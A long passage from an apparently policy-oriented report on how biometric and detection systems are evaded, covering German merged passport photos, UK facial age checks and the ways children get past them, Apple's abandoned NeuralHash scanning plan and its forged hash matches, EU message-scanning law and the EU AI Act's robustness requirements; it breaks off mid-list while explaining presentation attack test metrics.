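A German passport can be valid for ten years, so one issued in July 2025 with a merged photograph could work until July 2035. Older photographs are harder to check because a traveller who looks different from the picture may simply have aged. The rule also doesn't cover some documents. In July 2025 the Berlin Immigration Office still told certain applicants to bring printed photographs (*Digitale Fotos für Aufenthaltsdokumente*, 2025).

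Photographers are the main remaining weakness. Encryption can show that nobody altered a picture between the studio and the office, but not that the photographer sent a genuine one. A dishonest photographer, or someone who had taken over a photographer's account, could upload a merged picture. That would be riskier than bringing in a print, because investigators could trace the upload. Ngan and Grother rate certified photographers who work without official supervision as less trustworthy than staffed offices, and Germany accepted that lower level of trust to protect the photography trade.

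Self-service terminals can also be attacked. An unsupervised terminal needs a way to detect presentation attacks, such as a merged picture shown on a screen. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* argues that digital photographs alone will not stop merging. Fraunhofer, a research organisation, has an interest in saying this because it develops software to detect merged pictures, but the point about photographers supports the claim.

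Germany also cannot tell whether the rule is working, because it never counted merged photographs before it took effect. When someone renews a document, the office keeps the old photograph at least until it issues the new document, and it now receives a much more trustworthy picture of the same person. If the law allowed it, offices could compare the two with the kind of software that does best in NIST's tests. Ageing would cause some false alarms, but by 2035 the government would have a far better estimate of how many people had shared a passport.

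## Facial age checks and children who get past them

The German government could require passport photographs to be taken under supervision, but a website that checks ages has to rely on whatever the visitor's own camera sends. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography, or certain content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to keep it from children with "highly effective" age checks. About one in 20 teenagers admits getting round such a check. Most of the known methods involve putting a real adult in front of the camera or avoiding the face check altogether, rather than fooling the software.

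Much of the evidence comes from Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, collected data from 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services. These services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Facial age estimates made up 68% of the completed checks on the pornography services. The sample does not represent the whole industry and leaves out the many sites that do not check ages.

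### From a face to an age

Unlike the face recognition that police use, age estimation has no watchlist and does not need to identify the person. Developers train a model on photographs of people whose ages they know. The model then estimates the age of a new face, and the service compares that estimate with a set limit. People of the same age can look years apart, so even much better software would still make some errors.

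Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, puts the margin of error for facial age estimates at a few years. If estimates are off by three years on average, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, about 57% of estimates fall within three years of the true age. An adult site that accepted anyone it estimated to be 18 or older would then let in about 40% of 17-year-olds and turn away about 30% of 20-year-olds.

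Many British shops that sell alcohol ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID. Online services can likewise set a "challenge age" above the legal limit. Anyone whose estimated age is below it has to prove their age another way, for example with a passport. The table applies the same invented error to 1,000 people of each age.

| Estimated age needed to pass | 17-year-olds let in | 20-year-olds wrongly refused | 25-year-olds wrongly refused |
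|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (no buffer) | about 400 | about 300 | about 30 |
| 21 | about 140 | about 600 | about 140 |
| 25 | about 20 | about 910 | about 500 |

A seven-year buffer keeps out nearly all 17-year-olds, but very few people in their early twenties can then pass on the face check alone. The rest have to show a document or give up. Real errors also don't follow a bell curve exactly. If a model tends to overestimate the ages of one ethnic group, for instance, it will let in more of that group's children.

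Just under two-thirds of the services in Ofcom's sample that used face estimates had set a challenge age, a buffer above the minimum age, most often at 21. Four of the five social media services that put adult content behind an age check had not set one. A service without this buffer will probably let in many 17-year-olds who did nothing to deceive it. Surveys of whether children have evaded a check will not count them.

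### How children get past a check

| Way past the check | What the face model does | Evidence on how common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Looking older, without trying to | Overestimates the age | No measurement from real use |
| A picture of someone else, or an altered appearance | Estimates an age from a misleading image | Scattered reports, "low volume" according to vendors |
| An adult's account or help | Judges a real adult correctly, or does not run | No separate figure |
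| A connection through another country | Does not run | 5% of children aged 11 to 17 in six months |
| A pornography site with no check | Does not run | 4% of children aged 8 to 14 in a month |

Only the first two rows describe failures of the face model. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, told Ofcom that attacks with false images or documents typically succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened its safeguards. Vendors have an interest in blaming their customers' settings, but the claim is plausible because Ofcom found services that had left out recommended safeguards.

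There is less evidence on disguise. CaraComp's *Age Verification for Online Safety Act* (2026), a blog post by a face recognition vendor, describes a 12-year-old boy whose age a scan estimated as 15, and illustrates the story with a child who has altered his face. But three years is an ordinary error for this kind of software, so a scan might give the same estimate for an undisguised 12-year-old. An estimate of 15 would also be too low to pass a check for 16 or 18.

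A more accurate face model would not stop children from using borrowed accounts. If an older brother completes the check and hands over the phone, the software has estimated his age correctly, but a child is using the account. Some parents help knowingly, and some families share an account that an adult has already verified.

Virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a connection appear to come from another country, have had the most publicity. Ofcom cites estimates that the number of daily VPN app users in Britain rose from 1.2 million before the rules to 2.2 million by May 2026, but these do not separate children from adults. In a March 2026 survey of 2,167 children aged 11 to 17, a quarter had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. A survey limited to people who had viewed pornography online found a much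 higher figure, 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds.

In another survey, 16% of children aged 13 to 17 said they knew how to get round a strong age check, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. Survey results differ on how much evasion involves VPNs. If 5% of children used VPNs to get round checks, VPNs would seem to explain nearly all evasion, but the charity Internet Matters found that only 7% of children who had bypassed an age check had used one. These results are hard to reconcile unless the children meant different things by getting round a check, and some may have counted typing in a false date of birth. Ofcom also warns that children may not admit evasion to a researcher.

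Tracking software avoids that problem. Ofcom had it installed on the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 and recorded 28 days of use for each child. About 8% visited a pornography site, and 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks. The other half, roughly 28 children, found sites where they could watch without a check, and many used a search engine to do it. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in an earlier phase of the study, before the rules, and 25 different sites in the later phase.

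### What "highly effective" means

Ofcom's *Part 3 guidance on highly effective age assurance* explains how services should meet the legal standard. Ofcom judges a method on four criteria. Technical accuracy is how well it determines age in laboratory conditions, and robustness is how well it does so in actual use. Reliability means that its results are reproducible and based on trustworthy evidence, and fairness means that it avoids or minimises bias.

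Robustness is the closest measure of how a check performs against a child who is trying to beat it. However, it also covers performance in poor lighting and with cheap cameras, so a service can produce plenty of evidence of robustness without testing any attacks. Ofcom found that most services had dealt with some obvious tricks, but fewer could show that they had systematically tested their checks in real conditions.

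The criteria have no pass mark. Companies asked for numerical thresholds during consultations in 2023 and 2024, and Ofcom replied that these "may play a role" over time, according to Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness*. A pass mark would make it easier to compare products and prove a breach. It could also encourage vendors to tune their software to the test, and a mark based on cooperative volunteers would be a poor measure of how well the software resists evasion.

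Ofcom expects services that check age using faces or photo ID to include liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. Of 29 services that estimated age from faces, 25 said they used liveness detection, two asked for video selfies, and two were still exploring it. Some services also limit the number of attempts or make users wait between them. Most do not repeat a check once someone has passed, so they do not detect people using borrowed accounts this way. Ofcom wants them to consider repeating the check after a new login or suspicious behaviour.

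Age checks on dating apps may have achieved little without these safeguards. Two of the four apps in the sample had no liveness detection in late 2025, and several set no challenge age. In May 2025, before the rules took effect, 12% of internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps. The figure was still 12% in December, though it came from only 118 teenagers. Average time on each app ranged from one to four hours, so some of these teenagers had probably got in. After Ofcom intervened, the dating services began adding challenge ages and liveness detection. There appear to be no later figures showing whether fewer teenagers now get through.

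### Fines, TikTok and Pornhub

Ofcom began an enforcement programme against pornography providers in January 2025. By July 2026 it had investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of the services had responded by introducing age checks or blocking British users. It had fined seven providers a total of £4.38 million. The largest fine was £1.35 million, against 8579 LLC. Ofcom gave priority to the riskiest services, including those gaining users because they did not check ages.

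Social media companies have had more freedom to choose their methods. Four of the nine in Ofcom's sample relied first on age inference, which estimates a user's age from their activity. Some companies consistently treated fewer users as children than Ofcom estimated were using their services. Part of the gap may arise because Ofcom counted people who browse without logging in and the companies generally did not, but Ofcom suspects that some services missed a large share of their child users.

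In July 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok over "serious doubts" about its age checks (Young, 2026). Ofcom also told companies that use age inference to switch methods "without delay" or prove that their current method works, according to Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements*. Inference is weak as an entry check because a child has to use the service for a while before there is any activity to analyse.

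Two months later, Ofcom was investigating Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. Burt (2026), in *Aylo's device-level age checks may not meet 'highly-effective' bar*, reports that the inquiry concerns whether device-level checks are good enough. A phone or tablet with such a check can confirm the user's age to many sites, so people do not have to prove it to each one. This could reduce the amount of personal data in circulation, but it could also admit any child who picks up a parent's tablet, unless the device checks who is holding it. Ofcom does not seem to have announced a result.

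Aylo complains that uneven enforcement pushes users towards sites that ignore the law, according to Burt's *Uneven age check enforcement has warped UK's online adult content market* (2026). Aylo loses money when this happens, but Ofcom's data partly support its complaint. Traffic fell sharply at pornography sites that introduced checks in July 2025. Of 17 sites without checks, 10 gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. But total estimated traffic to about 21,000 adult sites fell by about a third, which means many visitors did not move to other sites. Some of the missing visitors may have been using VPNs that the data did not capture.

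### Checking for 16 instead of 18

Britain plans to ban children under 16 from ten of the biggest social media platforms starting in March 2027. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published in October, names four methods that could enforce the ban: photo ID, digital identity services, bank records and facial age estimation. Ofcom left out credit cards, mobile network checks and email-based checks, which it accepts for adults, because they can only show that someone is 18 or over.

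Facial age estimates are less useful at this limit because many legitimate users are close to it in age. With the same three-year average error, a platform that required an estimated age of 19 would let in about 14% of 15-year-olds. It would also send nearly 80% of 16-year-olds to a second check, although the law allows them to use the platform.

A 16-year-old is also less likely than an adult to have other proof of age. Stanciuc notes that all four methods rely on photo ID at some stage, and Ofcom estimates that 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have some. The remaining 6% would be a little under 100,000 people. Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100,000 could initially lose access. *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), an article on a VPN news site, gives 150,000 and applies the 94% to everyone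 aged 16 and over, which may explain the difference.

Ofcom acknowledges that "no age assurance method is completely robust against circumvention by children" (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s*). Within a year of the ban's start, Ofcom will publish a study of how children get round it. The government decided in July 2026 not to restrict VPNs. None of the four age assurance methods addresses VPNs, which can make a British child appear to be a foreign user, so the platform may never start the check.

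### Australia's "reasonable steps"

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s began in December 2025 and requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep them out. *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, compares the Australian and British rules and finds that they differ most on identity documents. Platforms in Australia may not rely on the age a user declares or compel anyone to provide government ID, whereas platforms in Britain will probably have to ask many users for it.

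Australian courts can impose fines of up to A$49.5 million for serious or repeated breaches, while Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of A$100 billion, the British maximum would be about 200 times the Australian one.

The British government presents its "highly effective" standard as tougher than Australia's "reasonable steps". An Australian platform that had taken reasonable steps could comply even if its checks missed many children, but a British platform with the same results would struggle to call its checks highly effective. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Ofcom has not specified how many children a check may miss.

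Australia's eSafety Commissioner reported in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, because one child can have several accounts and the total leaves out children whom the platforms never identified. In June, Ofcom questioned the age inference tools that some services use in Australia and suggested to ministers that Britain might need several layers of checks, according to MLex's *UK social media ban faces technical, enforcement challenges, Ofcom says* (2026).

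### Does evasion show that the policy fails?

*Online Safety*, a review by another law firm, RPC, argues from Ofcom's findings that the checks will not significantly reduce harm to children. In spring 2025, 70% of children aged 11 to 17 remembered seeing harmful content online in the previous four weeks. By the end of the year, after the checks began, the figure was 73%. RPC also points to the rise in VPN use.

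Ministers reply that they never expected to stop every child. The technology secretary wrote to Ofcom that "no ban can ever be entirely watertight" in the *June progress statement* from DSIT, the secretary's department. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, compared the ban to alcohol laws, which have not ended underage drinking.

A policy can work even if some children evade it, but that reply is convincing only if fewer children reach the content or service. There are signs of this on pornography sites. Among five children whom Ofcom tracked visiting such sites both before and after the rules, visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. Five children are far too few to prove the point, though the many visits that ended within seconds are consistent with it. There was no sign of a reduction on dating apps by December 2025.

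The social media figures are harder to interpret because a child may see harmful content if she evades a check, if age inference mistakes her for an adult, or if the platform's moderators miss the content. RPC is right that exposure did not fall, but evasion may not be the main reason. The planned ban also differs from the current rules, under which social media companies mostly use age checks to change what children see rather than to keep them out.

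Even if age checks reduce the number of children who watch pornography, they might also leave those who persist worse off by sending them to sites without checks. A group of technology lawyers warned Ofcom that such sites can carry pirated or illegal material. Ofcom could reduce this risk by acting against the sites and making them harder to find. In its tests, 33% of first-page Google results for general pornography searches, and 54% of Bing's, led to sites with no protections. Google and Microsoft have agreed to work on the problem.

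To judge the social media ban, Ofcom needs a count of the under-16s using the platforms before the ban begins. Germany had no such baseline for its passport rule. Tracking software like that used in the pornography study could give Ofcom one if the work is finished by March.

### More identity data from everyone

To keep under-16s out, platforms have to establish that everyone else is at least 16. Ofcom expects many adults will have to complete a check, though platforms may exempt those whose ages they already know from reliable information. Stricter settings make more people show a document. In the worked example, raising the challenge age from 21 to 25 more than triples the number of 25-year-olds who fail the face check.

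A breach at a contractor for the chat platform Discord may have exposed photographs of government IDs from about 70,000 users. The contractor used the photographs to review appeals about age, so the people at risk included users who had submitted ID to dispute an earlier decision. A service can therefore advertise a face scan that stores nothing and still keep copies of ID documents from people for whom the scan did not work.

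Services can limit how much data an age check exposes. Two social media companies told Ofcom that they process face images only on the user's device, and several pornography sites receive only a pass or fail from the vendor. But users can't easily confirm this. "There's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website," one participant told Ofcom's researchers. Someone who feels that way may move to a site with no check, giving it an advantage over competitors that follow the law.

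Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, insist that services must obey both safety and privacy law and should not trade one against the other. That is a fair statement of services' legal duties, but the two aims still conflict in practice, because a service that repeats its checks will catch more borrowed accounts and also process more faces and documents.

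Digital identity services could ease the conflict by letting people prove their age once and reuse the result. So far they have not been popular. Twelve pornography services in Ofcom's sample offered this option, but it accounted for only 2% of completed checks on such sites. One provider dropped it after a week because users were abandoning the process.

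## Scanning phones and messages for known abuse images

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. Two weeks later, a programmer made two clearly different pictures look identical to Apple's matching software. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, mainly citing privacy and the risk that governments would use such a system to search for other things. EU lawmakers have had a similar debate since 2022 and have so far excluded encrypted messages from the scanning they allow.

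### Fingerprints that tolerate small changes

A platform can look for known abuse images without keeping copies of them. A child protection organisation converts each confirmed image into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and the platform compares the hashes of its users' pictures with the organisation's list. The hashes programmers use to check files change significantly if a single pixel changes, so even a resized copy would not match. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) explains that a perceptual hash changes gradually as the picture changes. As in face recognition, the system reports a match if two hashes are close enough.

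Suppose each hash has 100 ones and zeros, and the system reports a match when two hashes differ in 10 places or fewer. The hash of a resized copy of a listed image might differ from the listed hash in four places, and the hash of an unrelated photograph in about 50. Changing the copy so that its hash differs in 11 places causes a miss, and changing the unrelated photograph so that its hash differs in only 10 causes a false match. If the operator raises the limit to 20, misses become harder to cause and false matches become easier.

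Scanning that misses abuse images helps the people sharing them, but deliberate false matches could also harm innocent people. An attacker could send someone harmless-looking pictures that the system wrongly matches to illegal ones. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), an academic study of Apple's software, showed that evasion was possible and also warned about false matches. A government that controlled the scanning could, for example, alter cartoons that mock it and spread them on social media. The system would then flag people who had saved enough of them, giving the government a list of its critics.

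Repairing a weak hash is harder than retraining face recognition to cope with masks. The old software produced every fingerprint on the list, and computing new ones requires the original images, which the platform usually does not have. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that moving a database to a new hash may be impossible. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes a defence that does not require retraining the hashing model, and reports that it reduced the success of white-box attacks on eight such models. The defence can also guarantee that no change below a certain size will turn a match into a miss, but an attacker can make larger changes.

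### What Apple planned

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced its plan to scan for known abuse images, along with two other child safety features, according to *The Problems and Complications of Apple Monitoring for Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Parsons, 2021). Google and Microsoft already scanned pictures on their own servers. Apple wanted the phone to do the first comparison, using a perceptual hash called NeuralHash, and only for photographs due to be uploaded to iCloud Photos.

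According to a paper Apple (2021) published later that month, the phone would attach to each upload an encrypted result that neither the phone nor Apple could read. Once an account had more than a set number of matches, initially 30, Apple's servers could decrypt the results for the matching pictures, including low-resolution copies. A second, independent hash would check those copies, and any that matched again would go to human reviewers. If the reviewers confirmed that the pictures showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States.

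Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photographs and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher, and chose a threshold of 30 matches, which should wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of a million photographs would contain one false match on average, and the chance of it containing 30 would be far below one in a trillion. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they would not be among nearly identical photographs, such as repeated shots of one birthday cake. It also assumes that nobody deliberately creates images that cause false matches.

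The threshold had a cost as well. A person who uploaded 20 known abuse images would never have come to Apple's attention.

### A false match within hours

On 18 August 2021 an anonymous developer published what they said was Apple's NeuralHash code, which was already on iPhones. Hours later, someone else produced two different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that the code was a generic version, not the one it would use for iCloud, according to Vice's *Apple defends its anti-child abuse imagery tech after claims of hash collisions*. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have the same weakness unless Apple changed the hash.

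Apple mainly answered that the second hash would reject forged matches before they reached its reviewers. Schneier (2021), in *More on Apple's iPhone Backdoor*, doubted that this check was in the original design, because the first specification did not mention it. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, agreed that Apple had left it out of the first announcement but noted that Apple had published it the week before. So Apple seems to have described the defence before anyone published a forged match, though after critics had begun to study the plan.

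The defence was probably good. 9to5Mac reported an outside test in which the two pictures did not fool a different matching system. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (Tsai, 2021) quotes a press report that an attacker would also have needed hashes from the secret list and more than 30 forged pictures, and would have had to get all the pictures onto the victim's phone. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, told Vice that forged matches could do little more than "annoy Apple's response team with some garbage images". A reviewer looking at low-resolution copies could still have made a mistake, but only by misjudging an innocent person's whole set of matches.

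These safeguards don't catch images that the first hash misses, because the second hash and the reviewers are applied only to what it has flagged. Misses are also easier to cause when the scan runs on a phone rather than a server, because attackers can study the software on their own phones. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* concludes that any neural network used this way will most likely always be open to manipulation. A company that offers end-to-end encryption cannot avoid the problem by moving the scan to its servers, because only the sender and recipient can decrypt the picture.

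### Why Apple gave up

Even before anyone forged a match, critics feared that governments would make Apple look for other things, such as political pictures on phones in authoritarian countries, as The Independent reported. Princeton researchers who had built a similar system wrote that it "could be easily repurposed for surveillance and censorship", since a service could swap in another list to match against.

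Apple's partial answer was to use only hashes that child safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied independently, let outside auditors check the list, and promise to refuse any request to add other material. The two-country rule would stop a single government from secretly adding a picture. But a government could openly pass a law requiring Apple to search for banned political material, and Apple might then have to choose between keeping its promise and doing business in that country.

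On 3 September 2021, 16 days after the forged match, Apple paused the plan, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers. In December 2022 it confirmed that it had abandoned the plan, the same day it announced end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data, including photos. It gave fuller reasons in an August 2023 letter to Heat Initiative, a child safety group. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's private files would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance of other kinds.

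The letter also mentioned innocent parents whom other companies' scanning had flagged. In the best-known case, Google closed a father's account after its software flagged photographs he had taken of his son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google, which also uses human reviewers, did not restore the account. The case involved an ordinary mistake about a new picture, not a forged match with a known abuse image.

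The forged match probably added to the pressure for a pause, since it came at the height of the controversy and made the system look fragile, but it is unlikely to have decided the outcome. Apple already had a plausible technical answer to forged matches in a second hash, but this could not reassure people who feared what a government might add to the list.

### The case for matching

Child protection organisations mainly argue that matching on servers already works at a very large scale. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2024, most of them from technology companies. In 2023 Meta made more than 30 million reports across its services, while Apple made 267. Apple's customers are unlikely to share so much less of this material, so the gap probably reflects how much each company looks for it.

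Report totals are a poor measure of how many offenders or victims there are, because many people may share the same picture and one person may be the subject of many reports. They also leave out altered copies that the software missed. But each circulating copy can harm the person in it again, even years after the abuse, and a single report can lead police to a child who is still in danger.

Supporters also think critics exaggerate the risk of false matches. In November 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that maintains a list of hashes, called matching known images effective and privacy-preserving, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Scientists had warned in 2023 that scanning the messages of one app's users in the EU would produce "millions of errors every day". The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic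 letter response* asked what that estimate was based on. It said that critics had made the same argument about PhotoDNA, an older matching system, and that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized".

The two sides may be talking about different software. If a service handled five billion pictures a day, Apple's measured error rate for known images would produce about 150 false matches. Software that tries to recognise abuse in new pictures is far less accurate, and at a hypothetical rate of one error in 1,000 it would wrongly flag five million. PhotoDNA's record is good evidence about accidental matches with known images, but it provides little evidence about new material or deliberate attacks. There seems to be no public case of a forged match leading to a criminal accusation.

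### Europe's temporary rules

Since December 2020, messaging services in the EU have needed an exemption from privacy law to scan messages. A temporary law provided one from 2021, but it lapsed on 3 April 2026 after talks on an extension failed, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) describes. Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, had expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations. On 23 July, the member states gave final approval to a replacement, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). It runs until 3 April 2028.

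The new law, *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), lets companies scan if they choose to. It excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted communications. Companies must keep errors to a minimum, correct them without delay and publish their false alarm rates, with the first reports due in early 2027.

The law's review requirement gives less protection against forged matches than Apple's plan did. A company must have a person confirm new material before reporting it, but the law does not explicitly require this for matches with known images. The omission is reasonable for accidental errors, which are very rare with known images. However, the software would treat a forged match as a known image, so a company could report it before anyone had looked at the picture. The law does require human oversight in general, and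 careful companies may review every match anyway.

### The unfinished permanent law

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. More than 450 scientists objected in September 2025 that people could easily get round the technology, according to TU Darmstadt's *Chat Control* (2025). Their letter, quoted in TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors*, also predicted "unacceptably high false positive and false negative rates".

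In November 2025 the EU member states dropped the explicit duty to scan private messages. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes critics who thought the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily". According to heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts*, scientists welcomed the end of compulsory scanning on devices but warned about voluntary scanning.

By late 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out end-to-end encrypted messages. They still disagreed about what companies could look for elsewhere, as a leaked German diplomatic cable from 18 November shows.

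| Position in November 2026 | Known images | New images | Grooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least nine member states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several others | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some others | Yes | No | No |
| European Parliament | Only for specific users, with prior approval | No | No |

A judge would give the approval, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. Parliament's position would protect the privacy of people who are not suspects, but it would also end the routine matching that produces most reports today. Searching for new images could in principle catch altered copies that no longer match the list, but it would also produce many more false alarms.

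Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists wrote again before governments met on 2 December to discuss their position. The seventh round of talks then ended without agreement, according to BRF's *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch* on 9 December. Voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages therefore remains legal under the temporary law, and the EU still has no permanent one.

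Research on evasion has had little visible effect on the legislation, although the scientists repeatedly presented it to lawmakers. The temporary law's recitals and its conditions for companies cover false alarms at length but do not mention people who deliberately cause errors. The stated reasons for excluding encrypted messages are the need for confidentiality and the danger that criminals would exploit weaker encryption. In the talks on the permanent law, France's representative called the same exclusion a concession to Parliament. The scientists' arguments may have influenced individual politicians, but concerns about privacy and encryption seem to have mattered much more.

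### Britain's power to require scanning

Britain has kept the power to order scanning, which the EU's member states gave up. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material in private messages as well as public posts, or to do its best to develop such technology. WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather leave Britain than weaken their encryption. In September 2023 a minister told Parliament that Ofcom could order scanning only where it was technically feasible. Ofcom does not appear to have used the power.

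Before Ofcom can require a technology, it or a body it appoints must certify that the technology meets minimum accuracy standards approved by ministers. Ofcom began consulting on those standards in December 2024. It matters whether "accuracy" covers performance against people trying to defeat the software, because NeuralHash made only three errors in 100 million photographs when nobody was tampering with them, but a programmer forged a match within hours of seeing the code.

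## What laws, standards and buyers require on resistance to attack

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require vendors to prepare for people who deliberately try to fool their software. The European Commission thinks this duty does not cover number plate readers, weapons scanners or age checks. Buyers of those systems usually learn how well the systems resist evasion only if they ask for a test or run one themselves.

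### What Article 15 requires

The Act sets its strictest technical rules for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* treats ordinary errors and deliberate attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which would include those caused by rain on a lens. Paragraph 5 requires it to withstand attempts by outsiders to change its output by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the vendor must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

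A printed pattern that stops software from recognising a face fits this wording well, but a scarf worn to avoid recognition may not, because the only "vulnerability" it exploits is that cameras cannot see through fabric. The words "where appropriate" also let a vendor argue that a particular defence is not worth its cost.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum score. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in the provisions and argued that lawyers and machine learning researchers need a shared vocabulary to apply them.

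### Which detectors the Act covers

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026 and left them open for comment until 23 June, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The table draws on examples from *Biometrics* and *Law Enforcement*, two pages on the Commission's website for companies.

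| Use | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching camera footage for a suspect's face | Yes | Identifies people without their active involvement |
| Checking faces of fans who step up to a stadium entrance camera | No | The fans take an active part |
| Confirming that people are who they claim to be | No | The Act excludes identity verification |
| Reading number plates | No | Looks for vehicles, not people |
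| Detecting weapons | No | Looks for objects, not people |
| Detecting unusual behaviour | No | Does not identify anyone |
| Estimating age | No | Age is not a sensitive attribute in data protection law |
| Flagging child abuse images | Generally no | Filters content without judging it as evidence |

The Commission's reasons mostly concern the rights of the people being scanned, which the Act is meant to protect, and have little to do with how much harm evasion could cause. A stadium that uses ceiling cameras to look for banned fans has to meet Article 15, while one that checks for them at the turnstile does not have to, though a banned fan has as much reason to fool either camera. Software that spots unusual behaviour, like the kind Weckert's shirt is meant to confuse in Berlin, would also be exempt.

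Police software that checks whether a picture has been altered is high-risk because it helps to assess evidence but, oddly, a border gate that only checks a traveller against a passport is not. Merged photographs are meant to fool those gates.

The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security. It bans most live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. It does not cover American schools or British police forces using detectors in their own countries, so even a broader reading by the Commission would not affect most of the agencies discussed so far.

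### When the duties start

Vendors of remote face recognition originally had until August 2026 to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the deadline to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The deadline for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, is 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use by the starting date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a police force and a shopping centre install the same face recognition software in November 2027, the police system must comply by that deadline, but the shopping centre's may never have to. The exemption could discourage improvements, because a vendor that redesigned an old system to resist a new attack might bring it under the Act.

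### What a vendor will have to show

Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must prepare technical documentation with signed test reports and a description of the system's cybersecurity measures. The instructions for buyers must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the vendor has tested. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist, calls for documented error rates and limits, and reports of tests under difficult conditions.

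If a vendor follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it complies with the legal rules the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this applies once the Commission has checked that the standard accurately reflects the law and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, announced the first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It has had this legal effect since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, but it covers how a company manages quality, not how well its detector resists attack.

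CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for attacks, *prEN 18282* (2026), has sections on choosing relevant attacks, designing tests, stating how much the attacker is assumed to know and setting acceptance criteria. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, vendors may use another and justify the choice in their documentation. The introduction warns that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. The catalogue entry lists publication for 12 January 2027, and the Commission would still have to review the standard after that.

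The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", such as artificial noise that misleads image recognition. A mask changes a face too much to fit this definition. The draft's broader definition of "model evasion" might cover masks, but a vendor could easily concentrate on computed patterns and neglect the masks, wigs and borrowed photographs that people actually use.

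A vendor of remote face recognition can assess its own product if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it. Once the cybersecurity standard is in force, its acceptance criteria may therefore be the main safeguard against a vendor assessing its own product too leniently.

### How a presentation attack test works

Vendors of biometric systems already have an international standard for testing whether a system notices presentation attacks. It is ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose current edition is ISO/IEC (2023). The testers choose several types of attack, such as printed photographs and silicone masks. They make examples of each type and present them to the sensor many times. Genuine users also present themselves, so that the testers can measure two error rates:

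- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine.
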